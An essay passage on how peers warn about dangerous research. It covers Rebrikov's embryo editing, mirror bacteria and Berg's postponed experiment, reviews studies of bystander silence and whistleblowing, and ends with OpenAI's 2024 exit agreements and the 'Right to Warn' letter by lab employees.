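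Scientists in several countries objected at once. Jennifer Doudna said the technology was not ready, and others pointed out that doctors usually have safer ways to stop a mother passing on HIV. Rebrikov then turned to an inherited form of deafness caused by faults in the GJB2 gene. If both parents have two faulty copies, all their children will be deaf, so choosing among their embryos cannot help. This gave editing a clearer purpose than it had in He Jiankui's trial. Critics replied that deafness is not life-threatening and does not justify exposing a child to unknown risks.

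In July the head of the World Health Organization said regulators everywhere should allow no further work of this kind until its implications had been properly considered. Russia's rules were unclear, and the outcome depended largely on how officials would interpret them. In October the Russian health ministry endorsed the WHO's position and said it would be premature to permit clinical use. Rebrikov said he would not transfer an embryo without approval, and he continued his experiments in the laboratory. He is not known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

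The criticism changed Rebrikov's choice of disease but did not persuade him to give up the idea. The ministry's refusal to permit it probably mattered more. Officials could respond before any transfer because he had said what he wanted to do, whereas He Jiankui had concealed a trial already under way.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and DNA. These may be useful as medicines, because the body's enzymes are slow to break them down.

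The same resistance would be dangerous in something that could multiply. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it, but it could live on nutrients without handedness, such as glycerol.

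Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but changed course after studying the risks. She and other biologists who knew how to build cells examined the problem with immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant disease. Several had at first doubted that the danger was serious. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Adamala, published a warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders make clear they would not pay for such work.

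Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research should stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, is an especially hard case. It could make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou has made large mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* that a mirror organism remains a distant prospect and that research on the molecules should continue. The scientists who issued the warning also want to protect work on mirror-image drugs, so the two sides mainly disagree about how far short of a living cell researchers should stop.

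### Why these warnings were easier to give

In all three cases, critics could discuss the plan without breaking a confidence. Mertz described hers to a class, Rebrikov gave interviews, and researchers had discussed mirror cells in scientific papers. He Jiankui's confidants had to decide whether a rumour was true or whether a friend would feel betrayed, but the critics in these cases did not.

The critics were also hard to dismiss. Pollack worked on tumour viruses himself, and Berg knew and respected him. No one could plausibly accuse Adamala of misunderstanding mirror cells or envying the people who wanted to build them. The hazards were easy to explain. A gut bacterium might cause cancer, an edited child might suffer from a mistake in their DNA, and a mirror bacterium might escape the immune system. A funder could understand the fear about mirror bacteria in a minute, even though the mirror-life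 group needed hundreds of pages to show that it was plausible.

Pollack and Doudna lost little by speaking, because Berg had no control over Pollack's job and Rebrikov had none over Doudna's. Adamala lost more, because she gave up a research project. People who heeded a warning could also lose a great deal. Mertz might otherwise have been the first person to copy a gene in bacteria. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy frog DNA, which he had chosen partly because it seemed safer. Berg was upset at not being first, and Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of the method.

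These advantages do not guarantee success. The Tuskegee researchers published their work, and Irwin Schatz explained in a short letter what was wrong with it, but the study continued for another seven years. The PHS had already spent decades on it, and stopping would have meant admitting that it had harmed the men. Berg only had to postpone an experiment he had not yet done. This is a strong reason to question an experiment before it starts, even though the evidence of danger is weaker then.

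### The hazard that proved small

The danger Pollack feared does not seem to have been real. Within a few years, experience with recombinant DNA had convinced most specialists that the risks were minimal, and after two decades and millions of experiments nobody had documented any harm to public health. The case therefore shows that a peer's warning can change what a laboratory does, but not that the warning prevented a disaster.

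It may also show that Berg's safety standard was too strict. Every experiment carries some risk, so a scientist who insisted on none would never run one. But in 1971 he had little evidence about what the altered bacteria would do, and they could have harmed people who had no say. It was reasonable to postpone one experiment while he asked virologists about it. The international moratorium disrupted more research, but it lasted only about seven months, and the guidelines that followed allowed for revision as evidence accumulated. The NIH later relaxed them.

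Mirror bacteria are a harder case because nobody can test the worst outcome without first making the organism. If researchers heed the warning and it is mistaken, society loses whatever benefits a mirror cell would have brought, though chemists can make many of the useful molecules without one. If they ignore the warning and it is correct, they may be unable to recall the bacteria.

### Researchers who would not have listened

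Berg, Mertz and Adamala were all willing to change their minds, but a more determined or secretive researcher might not have been. He Jiankui carried on despite objections from several respected scientists. In a more extreme case, according to Cobb, the Soviet Union had started a secret programme to use recombinant DNA in biological weapons before the 1975 meeting. The organisers had kept such weapons off the agenda, although one working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty banning them. A conference statement would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme.

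However, willingness to listen is not always obvious at the start. Berg thought Pollack's concern was absurd and changed his mind only after months of discussion. A colleague who gave up after the first telephone call would have concluded that Berg could not be persuaded. Pollack kept arguing until he had an explicit promise, which others could check, as someone did by questioning Mertz at the 1972 conference. Porteus had one angry conversation with He Jiankui and took the silence that followed for agreement.

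Rebrikov is the closest of the three to a determined researcher. He still wanted to edit embryos after leading scientists had told him not to, and a government ministry refused him permission. With someone like him, a peer's objection is useful mainly because it can alert an authority that can refuse permission.

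## What studies of whistleblowing have measured

Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg after hearing about a risky experiment. In the case of He Jiankui, sixty people knew or suspected what he was doing, and none of them went public. A few famous cases cannot show which response is more common, or what makes people more likely to speak up. Researchers have studied both questions with staged emergencies, interviews, surveys and records of real reports. Hardly any of this work concerns dangerous research, so its value here depends on how closely the situations studied resemble those faced by peers who know of such research.

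### Emergencies that other people can hear

Darley and Latané designed their experiment after newspapers reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and done nothing, an account that later researchers have questioned. Darley and Latané put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One of the other voices was a recording of a man who said he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Each student believed that either no other student, one other, or four others could hear him.

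Among students who thought they alone could hear, 85% went for help before the voice cut out, about two minutes after the seizure began. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening and 31% among those who thought four others were. The difference between the first and last groups was large, though each had only 13 students.

The students who stayed in their rooms were worried. Many had trembling hands, and when the experimenter came in they asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. When asked afterwards, students in the larger groups said that the other listeners had not affected what they did. He Jiankui's confidants gave many reasons for their silence, but none mentioned how many other people knew. The experiment suggests that they might not have noticed if this had influenced them.

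The victim needs only one person to help. If five people each have a 31% chance of responding, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one responds is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, almost the same as the 85% for a single listener. But the larger group was much slower. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a lone listener would have helped about half the time, while no one in a group of five would have helped.

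Later research has confirmed the effect on individuals and shown that it varies a good deal. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. It was weaker when the situation was clearly dangerous, when helpers risked physical harm, and when the bystanders were not strangers. The British Psychological Society describes an earlier experiment by Fischer and three colleagues in which a man became violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutal, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with company went to help.

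For *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues analysed security camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim in 91% of the conflicts, and the odds that someone would do so rose by about 10% with each additional bystander.

People who witness a street fight can see the danger and whether anyone has stepped in, but someone who hears about a dangerous experiment in confidence can't see the danger or what the other confidants are doing. They are also more likely to risk a friendship than a physical injury if they act. These conditions are closer to those in which Fischer and colleagues found a strong bystander effect, though scientists in the same field often know one another, which should weaken the effect.

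### The volunteer's dilemma

People can also have a rational reason to stay silent, since someone else may take on the burden of reporting. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this as a simple game and linked it to Darley and Latané's work.

Suppose N people know of a danger. Each of them gains b if at least one person reports it, and anyone who reports loses c, which is smaller than b. They decide at the same time, without talking to one another. A person who reports always gets b − c. A person who stays silent gets b if anyone else reports, and nothing otherwise.

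If everyone else were sure to report, it would be best to stay silent. If everyone else were sure to stay silent, it would be best to report. The only equilibrium in which everyone behaves the same way is therefore one in which each person leaves the decision partly to chance. Call the probability that any one person stays silent q. The probability that all N − 1 of the others stay silent is then q^(N−1), so a silent person expects to get b × (1 − q^(N−1)). People are willing to randomise only if both choices are equally good:

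b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

This gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that nobody reports is q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table shows the results when the loss from reporting is half of what each person stands to gain.

| People who know | Chance that a given person reports | Chance that nobody reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
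| 60 | 1.2% | 49% |

Sixty people are thus about twice as likely as two to leave the danger unreported. Most of that increase comes from the first few people added to the group, and the chance of silence never rises above c/b, however many people know. The cost matters more than the size of the group. If the cost falls from half the benefit to a quarter, the chance that all sixty stay silent drops from 49% to 24%. Cutting the group from sixty to ten while the cost stays at half the benefit only lowers the chance from 49% to 46%.

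The game also has equilibria in which one particular person reports and everyone else relies on them. Diekmann (1993) notes that there are N of these, one for each person, and that groups usually cannot reach them without coordination. If the members of a group can talk, they can easily agree on who will report. Matthew Porteus later wished he had called other confidants, and those calls could have led to such an agreement.

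Laboratory groups do better than the equilibrium predicts. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), people played the game for money. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were less likely than smaller ones to end up with no volunteer, contrary to the theory. *Let George Do It* points out that many large groups in real life also overcome such problems. The 49% is therefore useful for showing how the incentives work, but not as a forecast.

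Several of the model's assumptions also fail in the cases described so far. In the model, players know how many others share their information, but most of He Jiankui's confidants probably had no idea how many others he had told. According to the model, someone who believes they are the only one who knows should report. People can also wait to see whether someone else acts, but if reports are confidential, they may never learn that someone did.

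The model assumes that one report is enough, but in the Karolinska and Tuskegee cases it was not. When it takes several reports to get a response, a person acting alone has less reason to report. But people who report together may each suffer much less for it, in which case a larger group can be more likely to act.

Informed people also differ in how much evidence they have. Someone with a vague rumour may expect so little from reporting it that they would stay silent even if nobody else knew. Such people increase the number who know but add little to the chance of a report, so a report may be more likely when five people have documents than when fifty have heard gossip.

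The most important failure occurs when people share a reason for silence. If each of sixty people independently has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that nobody reports is 0.95⁶⁰, or under 5%. If there is also a 30% chance that all sixty hear the same reassuring story, such as He Jiankui's claim of ethics approval, and stay silent because of it, the chance that nobody reports rises to about 33%. It could never fall below 30%, even if thousands of people knew. Confidants who had all heard He's claim were likewise not fully independent of one another.

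### Why employees keep quiet

An employee has to think about a boss as well as other bystanders. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time business classes at a large urban university. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise a problem with their superiors, even though they thought it was important.

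Twelve of the 40 were afraid of being labeled something like "troublemaker" or "complainer". Eleven worried about damaging relationships they depended on, ten thought that speaking up would change nothing, and nine feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion. Eight did not want to hurt someone else. These numbers are too close to rank the reasons, but they show that social consequences worried people at least as much as formal punishment did.

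The social and career harms are connected. Milliken and colleagues suggest that a person with a bad label loses credibility, and coworkers then leave them out of discussions and stop cooperating with them. This makes it harder to do the job well, so their career suffers too. A law against dismissal would not prevent most of this, because it can happen without any manager making a decision that a court could overturn.

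Of the 34 people who had stayed silent, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and also felt unable to raise it. The interviewers counted only people who had some basis for this belief, such as a colleague's private remark. Most of the silent employees therefore knew that others were unhappy, so pluralistic ignorance cannot explain their silence. Hearing that peers are worried may be necessary before someone reports a problem, but it was not enough in these companies.

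Many of the employees had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others. One woman decided not to raise an issue because a colleague had already tried and the boss had been dismissive. The way an organisation treats one person who reports a concern can therefore affect many others who never file a report and so don't appear in any record of complaints.

This was a small group of volunteers, and most of their concerns were ordinary. The most common was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, and only eight people mentioned ethics or fairness. One of them thought he had a "moral imperative" to speak up for a colleague the firm was pushing out, but did nothing. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes a later laboratory experiment and two surveys of workers, in which Morrison and two colleagues found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence.

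### What scientists do when they see misconduct

Surveys of scientists come closer to the position of an informed peer. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded health research, was receiving only about 24 investigation reports a year from universities and other institutions. It surveyed scientists with government health grants to find out whether misconduct was really so rare. *Repairing research integrity* (Titus, Wells and Rhoades, 2008) reports that 8.7% of them had seen, or had direct evidence of, suspected misconduct in their own department over three years. *Survey* (Fisher, 2008) gives the sample as 2,212 scientists at 605 institutions.

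The scientists believed that 58% of the incidents had been reported to officials at the institution and that 37% had not been reported. *US research fraud poll sparks alarm* (Gill, 2008) gives the resulting national estimate as 2,325 possible cases a year, with about 1,350 of them reported to institutions.

Those 1,350 reports led to about 24 investigations that reached the federal office. Many of the complaints may have been groundless, too minor or outside the official definition of misconduct, which covers only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. But the survey cannot show how many serious complaints the institutions dropped. If the office had looked only at its own files, it would have concluded that scientists hardly ever see misconduct.

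A second survey had more encouraging results. Koocher and Keith-Spiegel surveyed 2,599 scientists with government health grants about a much wider range of problems, including carelessness, poor supervision and failure to get proper consent. In *Responding to Research Wrongdoing*, Keith-Spiegel, Sieber and Koocher (2010) report that 84% knew of at least one incident, and that 63% of those had tried to do something about it, often by talking to the person responsible. In *Peers nip misconduct in the bud* (2010), Koocher and Keith-Spiegel argued that an informal word can often prevent irresponsible research and is less risky than people fear.

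About half of those who intervened suffered no negative consequences, and 10% gained status at work. Two thirds said they would do the same again. Of the remaining third, about a tenth wished they had stayed out of it, and most of the others said they would have acted sooner or more forcefully.

However, the people who intervened judged their own success. One scientist's colleague confided that he was going to alter his data a little. The scientist appealed to the colleague's reputation, the colleague apologised, and the scientist was "quite sure" that he then analysed the data correctly. Porteus was similarly confident after he rebuked He Jiankui. Only 28% of those who intervened resolved at least one incident. Many were also dealing with a student or an assistant, who is much easier to correct than a laboratory head.

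The 807 scientists who knew of a problem but never intervened most often said that it was not their problem. In most of these cases the person was only remotely involved or someone else was already handling it, though the researchers had first taken the answer for an excuse. Others thought the evidence was too weak, could not think how to respond, or faced a suspect who was difficult or senior to them. More than a third of those who could have acted still had misgivings.

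Almost all the scientists (94%) agreed that researchers have a responsibility to intervene in serious cases, but only 60% thought their own colleagues would intervene or report. This low opinion of their colleagues was about right, since 63% of those who knew of an incident had intervened. The gap was mainly between what people believe they should do and what they do, although the first two figures alone could suggest pluralistic ignorance, in which people underestimate how much their peers care.

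The two surveys are hard to compare because Titus and his co-authors asked about official reports of serious misconduct over three years, while Koocher and Keith-Spiegel counted private conversations about almost any problem, however long ago. People with an experience to report may also have been more likely to answer the second survey. Together, the surveys suggest that silence is common but not universal, and that scientists are more willing to raise a concern privately than to file a complaint.

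### The people who report

Studies of known whistleblowers provide much more detail about each person. Beri and Baker used interviews and press reports to study 30 cases from 1978 to 2020. The whistleblowers were 45 years old on average, and most were mid-level employees or executives of large organisations. At least 67% made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

Beri and Baker give many of their results as ranges because the record was often incomplete. The lower figure counts only clear cases, and the upper figure adds the unclear ones. Of the whistleblowers, 57–67% suffered retaliation. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unfairly, and four people (13%) are known to have received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

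At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, though many also had others. A third had a grudge, and 27% had some financial reason. The three main deterrents they had to overcome, each present in at least 40% of cases, were fear of retaliation, social consequences, and doubt that anyone would act on the report.

Under American law, company insiders who report drug-marketing fraud can receive a share of the money the government recovers, which makes their cases a useful test of motives. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had brought such cases. Beri and Baker note that these people named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they stood to receive 15–25% of the proceeds. The interviewees had good reason to present themselves well, though, so their answers don't rule out money as a motive. Half reported stress-related health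 problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who had brought each one to light. Employees accounted for 17%, more than the financial regulator or the companies' auditors. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given significantly different responsibilities as a result.

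None of these studies can show why some people report and others do not, because they lack a comparable group of people who stayed silent. Suppose 1,000 employees witness a fraud, 900 of them think it is morally wrong, and 100 report it. If morality makes no difference to who reports, 90 of the 100 whistleblowers will have moral objections. A researcher who interviewed only the whistleblowers would find that 90% had moral objections and might conclude that conscience drives people to report. But 810 of the 900 silent employees, also 90%, had the same objections. The survey of scientists suggests that researchers could easily make this mistake, since 94% of the scientists accepted a duty to intervene and many of them had never done so.

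Beri and Baker looked for information on colleagues who had kept quiet in each case, but found too little to publish.

Selection also distorts the retaliation figures. Public lists favour famous cases, and fired employees may become famous by suing or talking to journalists, so the rate of 57–67% is probably too high for reports in general. The survey of scientists, in which about half suffered no consequences, may understate retaliation for serious reports because it includes gentle conversations with subordinates. Someone who publicly accuses a powerful employer is more like the whistleblowers on the public lists.

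### Money and moral motives

The best evidence that rewards encourage whistleblowing comes from a comparison between industries. Employees who expose fraud against the US government can receive part of the money it recovers. Such rewards are especially relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries, and they found no sign that the health-care cases were more frivolous. Health-care companies differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

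The SEC's reward programme pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. It received almost 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker found that only four of the thirty whistleblowers they studied had used a procedure that could have paid them, so the modest role of money in those cases is weak evidence of what larger or more widely available rewards would do.

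Paying people to report might displace their moral motives. Someone who would have reported out of duty may feel that a reward turns a good deed into a transaction, or may fear that others will see it that way. Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, cited by Beri and Baker, concluded that rewards make people more likely to report but found conflicting evidence on whether they displace moral motives. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested this in a laboratory game where participants could report a fraud that harmed the public. Rewards clearly increased reporting and did not substantially weaken the wish for social approval.

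Their other result may matter more for dangerous research. When other people could judge the whistleblower, participants reported more often if the public understood the harm and less often if it did not. A scientist who warns about an unfamiliar risk may therefore get less social support than one who exposes a familiar kind of fraud, even if the unfamiliar risk is much greater.

Rewards might also attract false reports. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If false accusations often led to fines, companies would have less reason to obey the law, because they might be punished either way. Careful investigation can prevent this, but it requires enough staff. Critics cited by Beri and Baker consider the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people far too small for the tens of thousands of tips it receives.

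An innocent scientist may lose months of work and some colleagues' trust because of a false alarm about their research, even if investigators eventually reject it. This is a reason to keep early inquiries confidential and to be careful about paying for unchecked suspicions.

### Protection and anonymity

Legal protection involves a similar trade-off. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower protection*, ran an experiment in which employees could report a manager's misconduct to a prosecutor. Employees who performed poorly could make a false report to protect themselves from dismissal. When the rules protected anyone who claimed to believe there was misconduct, employees made more reports, both true and false. The false reports made prosecutors less inclined to investigate, which deterred managers less from misconduct. Requiring evidence of actual misconduct reduced these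 problems.

The experiment does not show what a law should require. Its participants knew whether the manager had committed a violation, whereas a real employee often knows only some of the facts. A test of reasonable belief, which requires only good grounds for the belief, lies between the two rules.

There is less evidence on anonymity. Only four of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers are known to have sought it, and two of them were later identified. But anonymous reporters are less likely to become famous, so public lists will miss most of them. Some people also prefer to be known, because an employer who punishes a publicly identified whistleblower has to explain why. Anonymity must make reporting less risky for at least some people, but it also makes it harder for investigators to ask follow-up questions.

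### Confidence that someone will act

A quarter of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed gave futility as a reason for staying silent, and lack of trust in a response was a deterrent in 40–83% of Beri and Baker's cases. Protection and rewards do little for people who expect nobody to read their report. Such people don't expect to receive a reward that depends on a successful penalty, and protection makes reporting safer without making it more likely to have an effect.

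Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied records from a company that runs reporting hotlines for many American firms. Firms whose employees used the hotlines more later faced fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. This suggests that a hotline with almost no reports may be a sign that employees do not trust it.

The study cannot prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because a well-run firm may both encourage its staff to speak up and break fewer laws. Even so, the result makes it hard to defend discouraging internal reports as a way to keep a firm out of trouble.

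Institutions also seem to have supported people who intervened more often than scientists expect. In Koocher and Keith-Spiegel's survey, people who intervened felt unsupported by their institution in only about 5% of cases. But many of them had settled the matter without involving the institution, and a university has much less to lose from correcting a careless assistant than the Karolinska Institute had from admitting that a star surgeon's papers were false.

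### Harm that has not happened yet

Most of these studies concern past or ongoing wrongdoing. In the cases Beri and Baker studied, at least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general nature and scale of what was happening, and in 80% it was continuing when they found out. The figures on corporate fraud, drug marketing and fabricated data likewise come from cases with documents to check and rules someone had allegedly broken. They are a poor guide to how often people warn about an experiment that might turn out badly, or how employers treat those who do.

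Rewards are especially hard to apply to dangerous research. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalty, so a similar scheme would offer nothing to someone who reported a legal but reckless plan, or who warned early enough to prevent the violation. A government could instead pay for useful warnings, but someone would then have to judge how much a warning was worth when the disaster never occurred.

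The social penalties for speaking up are more likely to carry over. The employees in Milliken and colleagues' interviews were often silent about poor decisions and flawed procedures, where nobody had clearly broken a rule. If fear of being labeled badly can stop people from mentioning such problems, it could easily stop them from predicting a catastrophe, which is more embarrassing to get wrong. The bystander experiments also used situations that participants found confusing. In Darley and Latané's study, 26 of 65 students recalled thinking that they didn't know exactly what was happening, and 20 recalled thinking that it must be fake.

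In the volunteer's dilemma, such doubt makes silence more likely. Suppose that anyone who reports loses a tenth of what each person would gain from preventing the harm. If all sixty people are sure that a report would prevent it, the chance that nobody reports is about 10%. If they instead see only a one in five chance that the danger is real and that a report would stop it, the expected benefit falls to a fifth. The loss from reporting is then half the expected benefit, and the chance of silence rises to 49%. If they put that chance below one in ten, anyone who reported would expect to lose more than they gained, so all sixty stay silent. Better evidence can therefore raise the chance of a report as much as a large reduction in what reporters lose, and an adviser who helps someone judge whether a danger is real may be as useful as a lawyer who protects them.

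In this calculation, b is each person's own gain, including their concern for others. When the possible victims are millions of strangers, the benefit to the world may be far greater than what a person weighs against their career. Someone can then have a very strong moral reason to report a danger they think is unlikely, while still having a strong personal reason to keep quiet.

Koocher and Keith-Spiegel's survey contains the most relevant successes, because some of the scientists stopped a colleague before any bad data existed. These scientists usually knew the person, could look at the work and understood what the rules required, advantages that a worried outsider often lacks. Private persuasion is less likely to be enough when the danger is uncertain and the researcher is determined.

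The cases also differ in timing. The wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's cases typically lasted about three years, so a whistleblower who takes most of a year to report a continuing fraud can still stop much of it. Porteus had at most three months before the embryo transfer, so even a delay that would be normal in a fraud case would have been too long.

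## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 call for a right to warn

The employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed often feared informal penalties for speaking up, such as a bad reputation. People leaving OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, faced a written penalty. Until May 2024, its exit papers asked them to promise never to criticise the company, and it warned them that refusing could cost them shares worth millions of dollars.

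### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity that vested, meaning they earned it over time. Employees assumed that vested equity was theirs to keep. Vox obtained hundreds of pages of company documents and found that OpenAI had given itself ways to take it back.

Under the founding documents of the company that held the equity, departing employees lost their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. The release they received included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although its name suggests only a routine promise not to sue.

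OpenAI also had complete discretion over who could take part in tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff could sell their equity. OpenAI shares were not traded on a stock market, so a person excluded from these sales might hold equity worth millions of dollars and be unable to turn it into cash.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the agreement's main clauses. Signers accepted unlimited liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke the agreement, and they had to keep its terms "completely confidential". Vox's first article, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reported that even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation.

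In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to sign their exit agreements. When one asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing could affect the person's equity and that "we're just doing things by the book". A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Another departing employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his equity and told him he would be unable to sell it.

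OpenAI says it never took back anyone's vested equity, and nobody has shown otherwise. But the threat to do so could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, and Vox reported that most departing employees gave in.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. He came to believe there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. The NZ Herald, in an article syndicated from The New York Times, reports that in 2023 he urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety". By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers.

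Kokotajlo valued his vested OpenAI equity at about $1.7 million. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts it at nearly $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

Even after refusing to sign, he could not reveal what he had seen inside the company, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied. He could only give his opinion of the company, including that he had left because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. He wrote that he was not yet sure what he would want to say, that media attention scared him a bit, and that he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it. Most people signed, which is not surprising, since they had to weigh an almost certain loss of most of their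 savings against the chance that they would one day have something useful to say.

One participant in the discussion asked whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another thought that anyone who had signed such an agreement should probably not lead work on AI safety or policy, and that Kokotajlo's freedom to lead such work was worth more than the money. He kept his equity because OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, but he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign.

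Kokotajlo had not signed, so he could also talk about what OpenAI had asked of him. simeon_c had suggested that funders repay part of Kokotajlo's loss, and the 85% figure spread widely on Twitter. simeon_c thinks the discussion may have given Vox reporter Kelsey Piper some early hints, though she is not known to have confirmed this.

### Who knew before the press did

OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements since at least 2017, and had threatened their equity since 2019. The LessWrong post estimated from a list of former staff that more than 500 people might have signed. That is a guess at the maximum, since some refused to sign and others never received the agreements.

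Some signers did not realise what they had agreed to. Beth Barnes, who went on to lead the AI evaluation group METR, signed when leaving OpenAI and does not recall thinking that the company could cancel the equity or block its sale. Barnes assumed the agreement could not forbid true and reasonable criticism. Later legal advice was that the agreement was probably unenforceable. Barnes says that fear of a financial penalty never influenced any decision, but wanting a reputation for keeping agreements probably had some effect.

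Lawyers who advised departing employees also saw the terms, but they owed their clients confidentiality, and the seven-day deadline left employees little time to find a lawyer. Many employees still at the company apparently did not know about the terms.

Several executives had signed the documents, according to Vox.

| Executive | Document signed | Later explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, chief executive | The holding company's founding documents, in April 2023, with the powers to cancel vested equity | He "did not know this was happening" and should have |
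| Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer | A letter telling leavers to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units | The team had caught the problem about a month earlier, and the delay was "on me" |
| Diane Yoon, vice president of people | The same letter | None known |
| Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | The non-disparagement agreement | None known |

A chief executive may well sign long legal documents without reading every clause, and Altman may have meant that he did not know how staff were using these documents. Kwon's explanation is harder to accept, because the letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the founding documents without Altman's knowledge, but OpenAI did not directly answer.

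Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in an April 2025 court declaration, saying that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (quoted in Fortune, 2025). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration accompanied a brief in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI. The signatures are better evidence than the declaration, but they don't show what Altman had read.

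The secrecy clause barred anyone bound by the agreement from describing it, which explains why so many people could know about it for so long without the public finding out. A researcher deciding whether to join OpenAI would have seen that few of its hundreds of former employees complained, and could reasonably have concluded that they had little to complain about. The contract therefore helped to produce pluralistic ignorance, which usually arises by accident.

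### Exposure and release

Vox published its first article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised the next day, and on 22 May Vox published the documents with the executives' signatures. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company wrote to former employees on 23 May to say it would not cancel their vested units. It also said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release people who had signed one, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them.

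OpenAI's release emails were less consistent than its announcement. Some released the recipient from the clause, while others said that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, which sounds easier to reverse. Barnes pointed out that the original contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email was unclear. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received a release but noticed that he still had to keep the agreement's existence secret. He asked the company for permission before telling anyone that he was free to speak.

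The LessWrong post suggested a way round this problem, based on what some internet companies do. These companies publish a statement that they have never received a secret government order for customer data, and delete it if one arrives. Former OpenAI staff who were free to speak could say so, which would make everyone else's silence more informative. When the post appeared, only five people had publicly reported their release. But Piper believed that nearly everyone who had signed since 2019 had received the email, so many of those who said nothing were probably free too.

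### The letter and its four requests

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo. The six who stayed anonymous included all four who still worked at OpenAI.

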